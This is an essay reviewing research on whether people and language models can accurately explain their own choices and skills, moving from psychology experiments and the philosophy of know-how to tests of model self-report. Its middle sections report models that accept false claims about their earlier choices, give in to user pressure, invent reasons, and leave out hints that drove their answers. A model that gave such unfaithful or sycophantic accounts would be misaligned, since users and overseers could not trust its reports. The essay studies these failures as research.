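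Ericsson and Simon's account explains the stockings result well enough, because shoppers who hadn't thought about position had to guess. But the account needs independent evidence of what people attended to, or its defenders can dismiss any false report as being about something the person never noticed. Ericsson and Simon complain that the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed contain little such evidence, which makes it difficult to use those studies to support either side.

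### Reporting what counted in a choice

Nisbett and Wilson knew of one group of studies that didn't fit their view very well, in which clinical psychologists and stockbrokers could say, with some accuracy, how much weight they gave to different factors in their judgments. Nisbett and Wilson replied that these professionals had learned formal rules and could probably have recited the weights before looking at any cases. They asked for studies to check how much people's reports add to what those people could have said without introspecting.

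*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of this kind. Each participant made 100 choices between two options, such as homes to rent, that differed in nine attributes, including size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights by fitting mathematical models to the choices, as Atkinson and colleagues did for Prometheus's hotel choices. Unlike most earlier researchers, they allowed for people who simplify the problem, for example by considering only one attribute.

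The reported and estimated weights had an average correlation of 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in another. In a study of movies, where participants had to watch the trailer for one of their choices, the average was 0.57. About half the people in the home studies had relied on a single attribute, which makes a perfect score easy to get. Without these people, the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82.

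Morris and colleagues then recruited observers and gave them much more information than Nisbett and Bellows had given theirs. Each observer saw all the choices one participant had made and, unlike the participants, received a bonus for describing that person's weights accurately. Even so, the observers' average correlation was lower than the participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for movies.

This is good evidence that people know something about their choices that others can't easily work out. But they may have learned it by inference rather than introspection. The researchers point out that someone from Manhattan might infer that they are unusually willing to give up space for a good location, without having observed themselves making that trade-off. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, which discusses whether people can train their introspection, acknowledges that such inference is hard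 to rule out completely.

Participants were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes to make a choice than about their decision criteria. Between 35 and 47 percent correctly identified which shortcuts they had used, compared with about 17 percent expected by chance.

These results are compatible with the stockings study. Morris's participants answered questions about the attributes they had been shown, all of which are sensible reasons to choose a home. They weren't asked whether a home's appearing on the right affected their choice. People may be good at reporting the factors they deliberately consider but unaware of influences that would never occur to them.

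### Models that accept the wrong choice as their own

Wu tested for choice blindness in the kind of comparisons that developers use to train models on human preferences. In the human version, 50 people picked the better of two AI responses in each of 20 comparisons. In four of these, the next page presented the rejected response as their choice and asked them to justify it. People objected to only 9 percent of the swaps. One participant praised a swapped response as "specific and accurate", although it said that Lucifer is a planet. Other justifications described the response the person had chosen, so some people seem to have remembered their choice without noticing the swap.

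Wu then tested fifteen language models on 200 pairs of responses. Each model chose one response from each pair and gave its reasons. In the main condition, the user replied calmly as if the model had chosen the other response ("Great, so you preferred Response A") and asked what made that response stronger. A control condition used the same words but named the response the model had actually chosen, because asking again might itself change the answer. In a third condition, the user said that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider, without misstating the model's choice.

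Nine of the fifteen models accepted the false claim about their choice at most 1.5 percent of the time, while the other six accepted it 4 to 33 percent of the time. Models gave in far more often under pressure, at a median rate of 91 percent across the thirteen models for which this condition ran correctly.

When a model accepts a false claim about which response it chose, its reasons can change completely. In a pilot test, DeepSeek-V3 first called response A "unhelpful and repetitive". After the user said it had chosen A, it praised A for staying "focused, clear, and relevant". This was the only such case among 100 pairs.

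The good scores don't show that models know their own preferences, because a model, unlike the people in Wu's study, could look back at its original choice in its prompt. Wu tested how much this mattered by having the models give only a letter at first, without reasons. Four models then accepted the false claim significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. Six models still rejected it almost every time, and one accepted it less often than before.

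Wu concludes that some models were comparing the user's claim with the text of their earlier reasons. That may be right, but the letter was still in the conversation, so the correct answer was available even to DeepSeek-R1. Models may also be more likely to agree with a user when they have not already argued for the opposite view. A request to explain why A is stronger could prompt a model to argue for A, as a debater would. Either way, the reasons it gives are not the reasons for its original choice. The fifteen models included many small or older ones, such as GPT-4o-mini, so the exact rates may not apply to current models.

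### A secret that did not exist

In Wu's experiment, the model had made a choice before the user misreported it. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested a case with no earlier choice. Shkolnikov gave two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and answer only "DONE". After some further questions, Shkolnikov asked which option they had chosen. The answers were spread across all ten.

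A model's internal state depends only on its weights and the text it has processed so far. Up to the final question, the text was the same in every run, including the word "DONE", which the experimenter's program had inserted. The state was therefore the same too, so the model could not have already picked 3 in one run and 7 in another. The difference arose only when the software sampled an answer to the final question.

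The same models could report a choice that did exist. When the prompt said that the secret choice was option 8, they gave it a probability of about 99.9 percent. When Shkolnikov sampled a choice and added it to the conversation, the model's later answers favored that choice about 99 percent of the time, whichever option it was.

After a choice had been sampled, the model explained it, though no reason for it had existed beforehand. When the prompt supplied both a choice and a reason, such as that the option was even-numbered, the model gave that reason. So an explanation can report a real reason if the text contains one, but the model will produce a similar explanation if the text contains none.

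The wording of the question made invention likely. The model had to begin its answer with "I chose index N because", so it couldn't say that it hadn't chosen anything. The experiment therefore shows that a model can invent a reason for a choice it hadn't made, but not how often it would do so if it could decline to answer.

This has already caused confusion in research on models' beliefs. Luo and colleagues asked models about a secret choice at several points in a conversation, and concluded from the changing answers that the models' beliefs were drifting. Shkolnikov found similar changes when there was no choice to remember, and almost none when the prompt contained a choice.

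### Hints that explanations leave out

Other experiments follow the design of the stockings study more closely. Researchers add something to the prompt, check whether it changes the answer, and see whether the model mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models a few worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A, and the models began to favor A on new questions. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The models' step-by-step explanations almost never mentioned the pattern or the suggestion. Instead, they gave plausible arguments for the wrong answers.

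Those models were much weaker than current ones and had not been trained to reason at length before answering. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested models with this training. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent.

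A model can leave out a hint without inventing a reason. Ericsson and Simon quote an earlier psychologist, Karl Duncker, who thought that a record of someone's thinking is fairly reliable for what it contains but not for what it omits. It seems reasonable to read a model's explanation this way when the model briefly takes account of a professor's opinion and then also finds a sound argument. This doesn't excuse a model that constructs a bad argument to reach the hinted answer.

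Whether a model reports using a hint also depends on how hard the hint is to use. Later in 2025, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, repeated this kind of test with hints so complicated that the models had to work through them in writing. Their written reasoning then almost always revealed that they had used the hint. This fits fairly well with Ericsson and Simon's view that people can more easily report a process if they have to put its intermediate steps into words anyway.

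Mentioning a bias doesn't guarantee insight either. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match three handwritten answers to their writers' ages, then gave them the correct ages and asked them to explain their original guesses. One model attributed its guess to its own stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations. That model also had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence when it saw the answers without context. Those explanations may well have been correct, but anyone who had seen the ages could have given them, because the ages showed that the teenager had written the most formal answer. By Nisbett and Wilson's observer test, they therefore don't count as evidence of insight.

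In all these experiments with models, the model explained a particular choice, and the researchers controlled the hint, the pattern in the examples or the earlier answer in the prompt. A model could often have given a better account by rereading the conversation. When Claude explains how it adds 36 and 59, it has no such text to reread, because it learned the method in training and stores it in its weights. The experiments give reason to suspect that such an explanation is invented, but they don't test whether it is.

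## Is know-how made of facts that could be stated?

Whether a model could put a skill like Claude's addition into words seems to depend on what kind of skill it is. If knowing how to add means knowing certain facts, the model may only have to report them, but if it is a bare ability, like floating, there may be nothing to report.

Philosophers have debated this question about people since the 1940s. Intellectualists think that know-how, or knowing how to do something, is a kind of knowledge of facts. Anti-intellectualists think it is an ability or disposition.

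### Ryle's chess players

Ryle (1946) made the classic case against intellectualism in *Knowing How and Knowing That*. He imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The opponent can then recite them all, but he may still play badly because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position or can't work out how to follow it. Teaching him another truth about when to use each maxim won't help, since he could misapply that one too.

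Ryle turned this into a general argument, which he repeated in his 1949 book *The Concept of Mind*. Philosophers disagree about how best to reconstruct it. One version, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, goes roughly like this when applied to chess:

1. A player makes an intelligent move, so she is using her knowledge of how to play.
2. If intellectualism is true, this is knowledge of some fact, for instance that rooks belong on open files.
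3. To use her knowledge of a fact, she must first consider the fact.
4. Considering facts is also something people do well or badly. She has to think of the maxim about rooks and not one about pawns, so she must know how to do that.
5. If intellectualism is true, that know-how is knowledge of another fact, which she must consider beforehand, and so on without end.

The chess player would never even touch the rook. Ryle compares this to a world in which nobody can borrow money because nobody has any.

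The weak point is the claim that people must consider a fact before they can use it. Carl Ginet observed in 1975 that people leaving a room use their knowledge that turning the knob opens the door, usually without thinking about it. In *Know How*, Stanley (2011) similarly denies that knowing a fact is "inherently contemplative" and thinks such knowledge can guide action directly.

Ryle's defenders have rebuilt his argument without the weak step, which was that a person must consider a fact before using it. They say she must still know how to use it. Stanley replies that Ryle then has the same problem, because a person would also have to know how to use her abilities. If using knowledge always required further knowledge of how to use it, nobody could do anything.

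That seems right, but if stored facts simply take effect, like a reflex, it's unclear what they add to the intellectualist's explanation of intelligent behavior. Julia Tanney makes this point in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*. Tanney also argues that participants in the modern debate have misread Ryle, who used "knowing that" in a special sense, to mean considering rules and instructions to guide one's actions.

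In that sense of the phrase, Ryle's argument works, because using stated rules also requires the ability to apply them. A user can paste a whole chess manual into a language model's prompt, but the model's weights still have to turn the manual into moves, and they do this without a second manual that explains how.

### Knowing a way to swim

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived intellectualism in 2001 with an argument from grammar. Someone who knows where her piano is knows, of some place, that the piano is there. They argued that "knows how" works the same way, so Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if she knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride.

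Critics replied that other languages don't follow the English pattern. French speakers say that Marie "knows to swim", and Russian has a separate verb for this kind of knowledge. Pavese defends the grammatical argument in *Skill in Epistemology II* but thinks there is a better one, based on intentional action. Both sides agree that anyone who does something intentionally knows how to do it. Someone who defuses a bomb by cutting a wire at random doesn't defuse it intentionally, probably because she doesn't know that cutting that wire will work. So acting intentionally seems to require knowing a fact about the means.

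An example by Katherine Hawley suggests the same thing. Susie thinks her smoking annoys Joe. He doesn't mind the smoke, but he can't stand the way she unconsciously taps on the cigarette pack. Susie can reliably annoy Joe, yet it sounds wrong to say she knows how to. Ability is therefore not enough for know-how, though the example doesn't prove that what she lacks is knowledge of a fact.

Stanley and Williamson's definition has an obvious problem. Suppose a swimming instructor points at someone in the pool and tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner believes her, and she is right. He now meets the definition, because he knows, of a way to swim, that it is a way for him to swim, but he still can't swim.

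Stanley and Williamson answer that the beginner doesn't know this fact in the right way. Philosophers call the way a person thinks of something a "mode of presentation". A man who sees himself in a mirror without recognizing himself may think "his trousers are on fire" but not "my trousers are on fire". On one common view these are two ways of thinking of the same fact, but only the second will make him run for water. According to Stanley and Williamson, know-how requires a practical mode of presentation, which the swimmer has and the beginner lacks.

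Stanley later tried to do without this idea. He suggested that the instructor's sentence is true only of what the beginner could do after training, whereas knowing how to swim means knowing a way to swim in one's present physical state. Ephraim Glick's counterexample is Mary, a strong swimmer who forgets how she swims, though her body hasn't changed. She watches a recording of herself from the day before and learns that this is how she can swim right now, but she would still drown if someone threw her into the pool.

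Intellectualists seem to need practical modes of presentation, and critics complain that nobody has explained what they are. In *Practical modes of presentation*, Glick considers some candidates. A person using a hammer can think "this is how to hammer", and an onlooker can think "that is how to hammer", but it's hard to see why only the first thought is practical. The difference can't be that the user feels her arm move, because people who have lost that sense can learn new movements, and knowing how to solve a puzzle involves no movement. It can't be a memory of what the action is like either, because someone who last wiggled his ears years ago may have forgotten the sensation and still know how to do it.

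Glick's more serious objection is that even if people who can hammer have a special way of thinking about hammering, they might have it because they know how to hammer. In that case, their know-how can't consist of that way of thinking.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pavese replies by modeling practical modes of presentation on computer programs. A program breaks a task into the smallest operations a particular system can carry out and specifies how to combine them. A trained cook can follow the step "make a hollandaise", but a beginner needs "separate three eggs", and someone who has never held an egg needs even more basic steps. To think of a task practically is to represent it through instructions broken down into steps that one can already carry out.

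This makes the idea much less mysterious, since programs are well understood. It also brings intellectualism much closer to Ryle's view. On Pavese's account, anyone who represents a task practically can perform it, so the theory now includes the ability that Ryle said the stupid chess player lacked. A system can also run a program without being able to describe it. A pocket calculator, for example, can display only the answer and not the instructions it followed, though its designers could print them out.

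### A man who learned skills and forgot the lessons

Evidence from brain damage seems to separate skills from facts more directly. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes, including the hippocampus, from a 27-year-old man known as H.M., to treat his epilepsy. Afterward H.M. could remember almost no new facts or events for more than a few minutes, so his doctors had to introduce themselves every morning.

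Yet he could learn skills. In one task he had to draw a line between the two outlines of a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror. Over three days he became faster and made fewer errors, although he didn't remember the earlier sessions and the task didn't feel familiar. He also got better at holding a stylus on a moving target (rotary pursuit). Later studies found that he could retain such skills for as long as a year.

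*On Amnesia and Knowing-How* (Bzdak, 2008) uses the amnesic patient H.M. as a counterexample to Stanley and Williamson's definition of know-how. H.M. knew how to do the rotary pursuit task, so by their definition he must have known that some way of doing it was a way for him to do it. But he couldn't retain facts of that kind, so Bzdak concludes that the definition is wrong.

Intellectualists could say that H.M. had the knowledge but couldn't access it. Bzdak answers that H.M. would not agree to any statement of it, and that leading theories hold that the hippocampus is needed to store factual knowledge, not just to retrieve it. The point about agreement is weaker than it seems, because when H.M. denied ever having seen the task, he was wrong about his own past, which is a separate matter from how to move the pencil. People who can't state the rules of an artificial grammar can still answer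 narrow questions about which letter may come next. Bzdak describes no comparable questions for H.M., such as which way to push the pencil when the line in the mirror runs upward.

Stanley and the neuroscientist John Krakauer gave a different answer in 2013. They noted that at every session, someone had to tell H.M. what the task was before he could start, so factual knowledge did contribute to what he could do. But his drawing improved from one day to the next, even though he needed those instructions every day. The instructions can't explain the improvement, so he was gaining something else with practice.

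Ellen Fridland's objection to intellectualism starts from this kind of gain, which healthy people make too. She argues that Stanley and Williamson's theory has no place for motor control, the continual fine adjustment of a movement under way. If she is right, know-how is not made only of facts. Stanley and Krakauer seem to accept this, but other intellectualists resist it. Yuri Cath suggests that motor control may be necessary for know-how without being part of it. Pavese counts the brain's motor commands as practical representations, since they also break a task down into basic operations, although they don't involve concepts.

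Pavese's answer may save intellectualism, but only by including things that nobody would expect H.M. or anyone else to be able to say. So even if intellectualism is true in this form, it gives no reason to think that people can explain their skills.

### Why neither view settles who can explain

Some critics of intellectualism argue that know-how can't consist of facts, because anyone who knows a fact must be able to state it and skilled people often can't state what they know. The intellectualist's best reply goes back to Jerry Fodor, who in 1968 distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing how to explain how one does it. Someone can know a fact in a form she can't put into words, just as a calculator contains a program it can't display.

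Stanley thinks know-how can always be put into words in a thin sense. A punch-drunk boxer who can't describe his technique can act it out and say, "This is the way I fight against a southpaw." Similarly, a language model could work through a sum and say, "This is how I add." That would be true, but a reader would learn nothing about the method beyond what the worked sum already showed.

Anti-intellectualism doesn't rule out good explanations either. Ryle held that it is always possible in principle to say why a skilled person tends to succeed. People cooked and reasoned before anyone wrote cookbooks or logic textbooks, and the principles in those books came from what good cooks and reasoners were already doing. A good cook could also write the cookbook. Ryle did write that experts in subjects such as mathematics or literary style "cannot tell us what they know", but he seems to have meant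 that they can't pass on a skill just by stating truths, as in his example of the chess player's stupid opponent.

On Ryle's view, the cook needs further abilities. To give good advice, a person must be able to abstract a principle from practice, express it and impress it on other people. A person may behave well and give poor advice, or the reverse. Language models are very good at expressing ideas and persuading people, but it is much less clear that they can abstract a principle from their own practice. A model that lacked only this ability would produce explanations that were fluent, persuasive and wrong.

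When people catch a ball, they shift their gaze ahead of it one or more times as it flies toward them, but they believe that they are watching it the whole time. Philosophers on both sides would say that these people know how to catch, yet they are wrong about what their eyes do, which researchers can state in one sentence. Intellectualists can say that the catchers hold the correct belief in a form that guides their eyes but not their speech, and anti-intellectualists can say that they have an ability and a mistaken theory about it. Both descriptions fit, but neither would have let anyone predict that the catchers' account would be false.

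It would have been more useful to know the format in which a system holds what it has learned, such as sentences, program steps or numbers in a network, and whether the process that produces explanations has access to that knowledge. Experiments can investigate both questions, in people and in models.

### What it takes for a network to follow a rule

It helps to know what it would mean for a model to contain a rule before asking whether the model can report it. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) takes up the philosopher Martin Davies's 1990 account of tacit knowledge, which is knowledge that guides performance but that its possessor does not or cannot put into words. Davies wanted tacit knowledge to require more than behaving as if one followed a rule, but less than looking up a rule that a programmer wrote into a database. The behavior of a network that sorts cats from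 dogs may fit "pointy ears mean cat" and "slit pupils mean cat" equally well, and its answers may not reveal which rule it uses, if either.

Budding illustrates Davies's three conditions with a toy network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin":

- **Semantic description:** the inputs and outputs stand for something. Here they are sentences about places.
- **Causal systematicity:** inputs that share a pattern of meaning pass through a common internal process. Every sentence about the Eiffel Tower reaches "Paris" by way of the same component.
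- **Syntactic structure:** those inputs share some property inside the network that makes them engage that component.

A network that had memorized each sentence separately would give the same answers as one that relied on a shared component, but it would fail the test of causal systematicity. An experimenter can tell the two apart because altering the shared component should change every answer about the Eiffel Tower, while altering one memorized link should change only one.

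Davies thought that ordinary neural networks could not meet the condition on syntactic structure. They represent "coffee" by slightly different patterns of activity in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the inputs about coffee have no single property in common. Budding replies that similar properties are enough to steer similar inputs into the same process, even if the properties aren't identical. Language models turn words into lists of numbers, called vectors, and words with similar meanings get similar vectors.

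As evidence that such processes exist, Budding cites experiments on GPT-J, an early open model, that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022. They disrupted the model's internal activity until it could no longer complete a sentence correctly, then restored the activity piece by piece to see which parts brought the right answer back. This pointed to certain middle layers. They then edited the weights there so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model mostly gave the new answer to rephrased questions too, and most unrelated facts stayed the same. We would expect this if the model used the same component for the different phrasings.

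The evidence for a shared process is stronger than the evidence for a particular location. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that edits elsewhere in the model worked about as well as edits where the tracing method pointed, so the method may not find where the model stores a fact. Budding acknowledges this and calls the evidence preliminary.

This example also differs from know-how, because it is a fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and GPT-J states that fact whenever it completes the sentence. To show that a model has tacit knowledge of a method of adding, researchers would need to find a component that, when altered, makes a whole class of sums go wrong in the same way.

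Even then, a network could satisfy all of Davies's conditions without being able to describe anything, because none of them mentions reporting. If Budding is right, there is a definite mechanism inside the model, so we can ask whether the model's explanation is faithful to it. Whether the model has access to that mechanism is a separate question. Budding also points out that an internal structure that is hard to describe in everyday words may be easy to describe in technical ones.

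### Are the valuable abilities beyond words?

Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell", the phrase most often quoted on this subject. His example was that people can pick out a familiar face among a thousand without being able to say how. But he also described the police Identikit, which lets a witness build a likeness by choosing a nose, a mouth and a hairline from a set of drawings. The witness couldn't have described the face unaided, but can communicate it when given the right format.

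Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026), in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, distinguish tacit knowledge that a new question can bring out from tacit knowledge that disappears when someone tries to make it explicit. Polanyi's pianist, who falters when he attends to his fingers, illustrates the second kind. Their formal argument is about a type of computer memory sold by a company that employs two of them. At one setting the memory keeps an exact record of its steps, at another it ranks possible paths, and no setting does both fully. This doesn't show that people or language models work the same way. The researchers do say, though, that the general law behind the ranking can be stated. Similarly, a teacher can describe a pianist's fingering even if the pianist plays without attending to it.

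Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, makes the much stronger claim that what makes language models valuable is exactly what rules can't capture. Cheng argues that if someone could fully explain a language model, there would be a set of human-readable rules describing its behavior on every input. These rules would amount to an expert system, the kind of program that dominated AI in the 1980s, for which engineers interviewed experts and wrote down their knowledge as if-then rules. But expert systems are weaker than language models, so Cheng concludes that no such set of rules exists.

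The argument depends on what counts as human-readable. Expert systems contained the rules that people managed to write, so their failure is little evidence about rules that nobody wrote. Any language model's weights, together with the instructions for multiplying and adding them, are already a complete set of rules for it. Each step is readable, but at 500 numbers to a page, the weights of a 32-billion-weight model would fill 64 million pages. If Cheng means rules short enough for a person to take in, the argument suggests at most that no short description covers everything a model does. That is very likely true, and Cheng cites a theorem that any explanation much simpler than a model must be wrong about some inputs.

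Some valuable abilities are easy to describe. No manual contains everything a good surgeon can do, but one of the most valuable things surgeons know is to wash their hands before operating, and that is easy to state.

Cheng also argues that skills are hard to put into words because words and rules come in separate pieces, so they can't capture quantities that vary continuously and all depend on one another. For example, in an old Chinese story, Cook Ding carves an ox flawlessly. His best wrist angle depends on the width of the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force he used, which depends on the earlier wrist angle.

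The planets are a counterexample. Each one pulls on all the others, so every orbit depends continuously on every other. Newton's law of gravitation still fits on one line, although working out its consequences is laborious. Cheng concedes that language "can describe any phenomenon" in theory, given a thick enough manual, and that the obstacle for Cook Ding's apprentice is practical. This is hard to reconcile with the later claim that such knowledge is impossible in principle to write down.

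In 2010 the sociologist Harry Collins sorted tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge, on Chuma and colleagues' reading, stays tacit because nobody could survey it all, and collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community. Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body, and Collins's example is riding a bicycle. Physics can fully explain how a bicycle stays up, but riders can't calculate fast enough to use the explanation. Cheng rejects this because engineers spent decades trying to extract experts' knowledge and failed. But those engineers relied heavily on interviewing the experts. If the experts lacked access to what they knew, the interviews would have failed even where a short rule existed.

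Cheng also argues that a language model can't explain itself, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that a sufficiently complex formal system can't fully describe itself from within. But the theorem shows that a consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some arithmetical statements. It doesn't rule out self-description. Gödel's proof relies on such a system's ability to express statements about its own proofs, and many programs print their own complete text. A model also doesn't need to describe itself fully to explain how it adds.

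Cheng conflates two reasons why an explanation might be missing. The skill may have no short description, or it may have one that whoever has the skill can't give. Recognizing a face may be an example of the first, though the witness with the Identikit can convey a good deal. An artificial grammar like Reber's is clearly an example of the second, since its rules fit in a few lines but his volunteers couldn't state them. So is Claude's way of adding, which Anthropic's researchers summarized in a sentence.

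Prometheus's hotel preferences can also be stated briefly, in five numbers. This is true even for the smaller models that never learned to report them, so their failure can't be due to the lack of a short statement. An experimenter who wants to test a model's access to its own skills should therefore begin with a skill whose rule is already known and fits in a sentence.

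## Rule-learning tests that compare what a model does with the rule it states

Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, built a test called ArticulateRules that resembles Reber's experiment. A model sees strings sorted into two groups by a hidden rule, sorts some new ones, and then has to state the rule. But the rules are much simpler than Reber's grammar. A typical one is "contains the word 'lizard'", and the researchers tell the model in the prompt that the pattern is simple and has a plain-English explanation.

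Shanks and St. John's information and sensitivity criteria also apply to these tests. The information criterion requires the question to be about what the model actually uses, and the sensitivity criterion requires it to bring out everything the model can report.

### Rules learned from the prompt

Each string in ArticulateRules consists of five words or digits, such as "song rome rain snow paris", and is labelled True or False according to one of 29 kinds of rule. Ordinary examples usually fit more than one rule. If every string containing "paris" is True, the model might be responding to that word, to those five letters in a row or to anything French. To narrow this down, the researchers altered strings in 15 ways, such as changing "paris" to "parisian", "cat" to the Spanish "gato" or "frog" to "fro g", or replacing the whole string with an instruction to label it True. A model that still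 gives the right labels is probably using the intended rule or something very close to it.

This removes most of the problem that letter pairs caused in the artificial grammar experiments, but can't remove all of it. Sherburn and colleagues point out that a model could be using the rule "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", and nobody would notice unless they tested the made-up word "zyrpluk".

In their first experiment, the researchers put 64 labelled strings in the prompt without changing the models' weights. For each model, they picked the three kinds of rule on which it classified ordinary strings best. They then tested it on altered strings, asked it to choose between a correct and an incorrect statement of the rule, and had it state the rule in its own words. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

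| Model | Ordinary strings | Altered strings | Choosing between two statements | Stating the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100 | 93 | 100 | 72 |
| GPT-3 | 99 | 90 | 45 | 7 |
| Curie, a smaller model | 94 | 76 | 44 | 1 |

GPT-3 classified strings nearly as well as GPT-4, but it did no better than chance at recognizing the rule it seemed to be following. GPT-4 always recognized the rule, but in more than a quarter of cases it failed to state it. People also find it easier to recognize something than to recall it.

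GPT-4's 72 percent is good evidence that it could describe its behavior, but not that it had privileged access, because the 64 labelled strings were still in the prompt when it was asked for the rule. Anyone who read them could have worked out the rule. Sherburn and colleagues found that a person needs only 16 examples to identify even the hardest one. They also say that their method can't distinguish a model that introspects from one that finds the most likely continuation of the text.

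Most of the work on ArticulateRules was finished by June 2023, so the models it tested are very old. Nobody seems to have published a repeat on current models, but other researchers have since run related experiments.

Ma and Xu (*Implicit In-Context Learning*, 2025) gave GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini three artificial-language tasks that psychologists had designed for people. In the first task, the models read short paragraphs containing nine invented nouns. Some of the nouns formed their plural with "-ka", as in "mawg" and "mawgka", and the rest took irregular endings. The models then had to supply plurals for six new nouns.

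When five of the nine nouns were regular, o3-mini used "-ka" 76 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for human adults in the original study. When only three were regular, o3-mini used it 57 percent of the time and the adults 52 percent. GPT-4o used it much less, 42 percent of the time with five regular nouns and 5 percent with three.

Ma and Xu afterward asked each model how it had chosen its answers and what patterns it had noticed. o3-mini named "-ka" as the regular ending in 10 of 15 runs when five nouns were regular and in 7 of 15 when three were. GPT-4o sometimes said that there was a regular pattern but never identified the ending correctly. With three regular nouns, o3-mini tended to use "-ka" more in the runs where it named that ending (a correlation of 0.66).

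These questions are fairly sensitive because a model can look back at the paragraphs, while a human volunteer has to remember them. For the same reason, the questions reveal little about self-knowledge. The objection about letter pairs also applies to the scoring. Ma and Xu recorded only whether a model mentioned a regular pattern and whether it named "-ka". A model that chose each ending because the new noun sounded like one it had read, and said so, would have scored zero even though its answer was faithful.

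Something similar happened in Ma and Xu's second task, in which the models read 24 sentences of an invented language and judged whether 96 others were grammatical. o3-mini rejected nearly all of them. When asked how it had decided, in many runs it answered that it couldn't find a general rule and had compared each sentence with the examples. This is a very poor way to judge new sentences, but it would produce the rejections that Ma and Xu observed. The answer may well describe the model's criterion accurately, even though it doesn't describe the grammar.

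Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, give another reason to be careful about grading explanations against the experimenter's rule. In their task, the learner sees sets of colored shapes and works out which ones count as "wudsy". For example, an object might be wudsy if it has the same shape as a yellow object. Language models matched people's answers at least as well as the best earlier computer models, which assemble rules from logical parts such as "and", "or" and "not". But the language models made different predictions about which rules people infer, so they probably don't assemble rules that way. If so, a language model could label objects correctly without containing the formula the experimenter wrote down.

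### Rules learned in the weights

Sherburn and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 until it labelled both ordinary and altered strings with more than 90 percent accuracy for ten kinds of rule. When they asked it to state the rule in 200 cases, it got none right. They then trained it on correct explanations for the other kinds of rule and tested it on the one they had left out. Accuracy stayed at zero for seven of the ten kinds. It reached 40 percent for rules about whether a string contains two particular words in alphabetical order, 15 percent for a particular word plus a digit, and 5 percent for a single word.

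A score of zero understates how much of the rule the model could state. After the training on explanations, its wrong answers often included the right word. When the rule was that a string doesn't contain "suffix", the model answered that the string contains "suffix" and a word starting with "s". When the rule was "contains the word 'bat' at least 3 times", it answered "Repeats the word 'bat' and contains the word 'bat'". Someone applying the second answer would label many strings correctly. Dienes and colleagues gave their volunteers credit for partly correct rules by applying them to the test strings, and that method would have been fairer here.

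The multiple-choice results also suggest that the model knew more than it could say. Before any training on explanations, it chose the right statement 84 percent of the time for rules of the form "contains both of these words" but only 8 percent of the time for "does not start with this word". Guessing would give 50 percent, so at 8 percent the model was telling the options apart but usually picking the wrong one. Perhaps it chose whichever option looked more like the strings, which could easily go wrong when the rule contains "not". Whatever the reason, this test doesn't meet the sensitivity criterion.

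It does better on the information criterion, but only for the kinds of alteration that the model had seen. When the researchers retrained the model without examples of one kind, in which formatting marks surround a word, it labelled such strings with more than 90 percent accuracy for only three of the ten rules. So the model might have been using rules slightly different from the intended ones. But Sherburn and colleagues read hundreds of its explanations and found none that correctly described its behavior using a different rule.

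When the researchers asked the model for the rule, the prompt still contained 32 labelled strings, and the key word changed from one prompt to the next. Fine-tuning had taught the model how to find and apply such rules, but each specific rule came from the examples in the prompt. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a model can report a rule stored in its weights, which would require removing the examples.

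In one experiment in *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances between Paris, labeled only as "City 50337", and cities at least 2,000 kilometers away. They then asked the model what City 50337 was, without showing it any distances. Averaged over five such cities, the model named the right one 56 percent of the time.

Another experiment used 19 simple functions, each with a random six-letter name. Each training example was a short program that printed a function's value for one number. If the function divided by three and rounded down, the program might print its value at 19, and the correct output was 6. After fine-tuning the model on 96,000 examples, the researchers asked it what each function computes. The fine-tuning had included no questions like that, and the model could answer with a line of code.

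The model correctly defined most of the simple functions, such as x + 14, but struggled with those that combined multiplication and addition, such as 3x + 2. Some differences between functions are hard to explain. For example, it defined x − 1 correctly about 65 percent of the time but showed no sign of being able to define x + 5. For x + 5 it often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3, so it could apparently identify that the function adds a small number, but not which one.

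Treutlein and colleagues checked whether the model was guessing by asking about the wrong function and counting how often it gave the target definition. A model that always gives one of the 19 definitions, whatever the function's name, would score 1/19, or about 5 percent. The fine-tuned model did much better. In a further experiment, it could also define functions such as x + 883, which nobody would guess from common sense.

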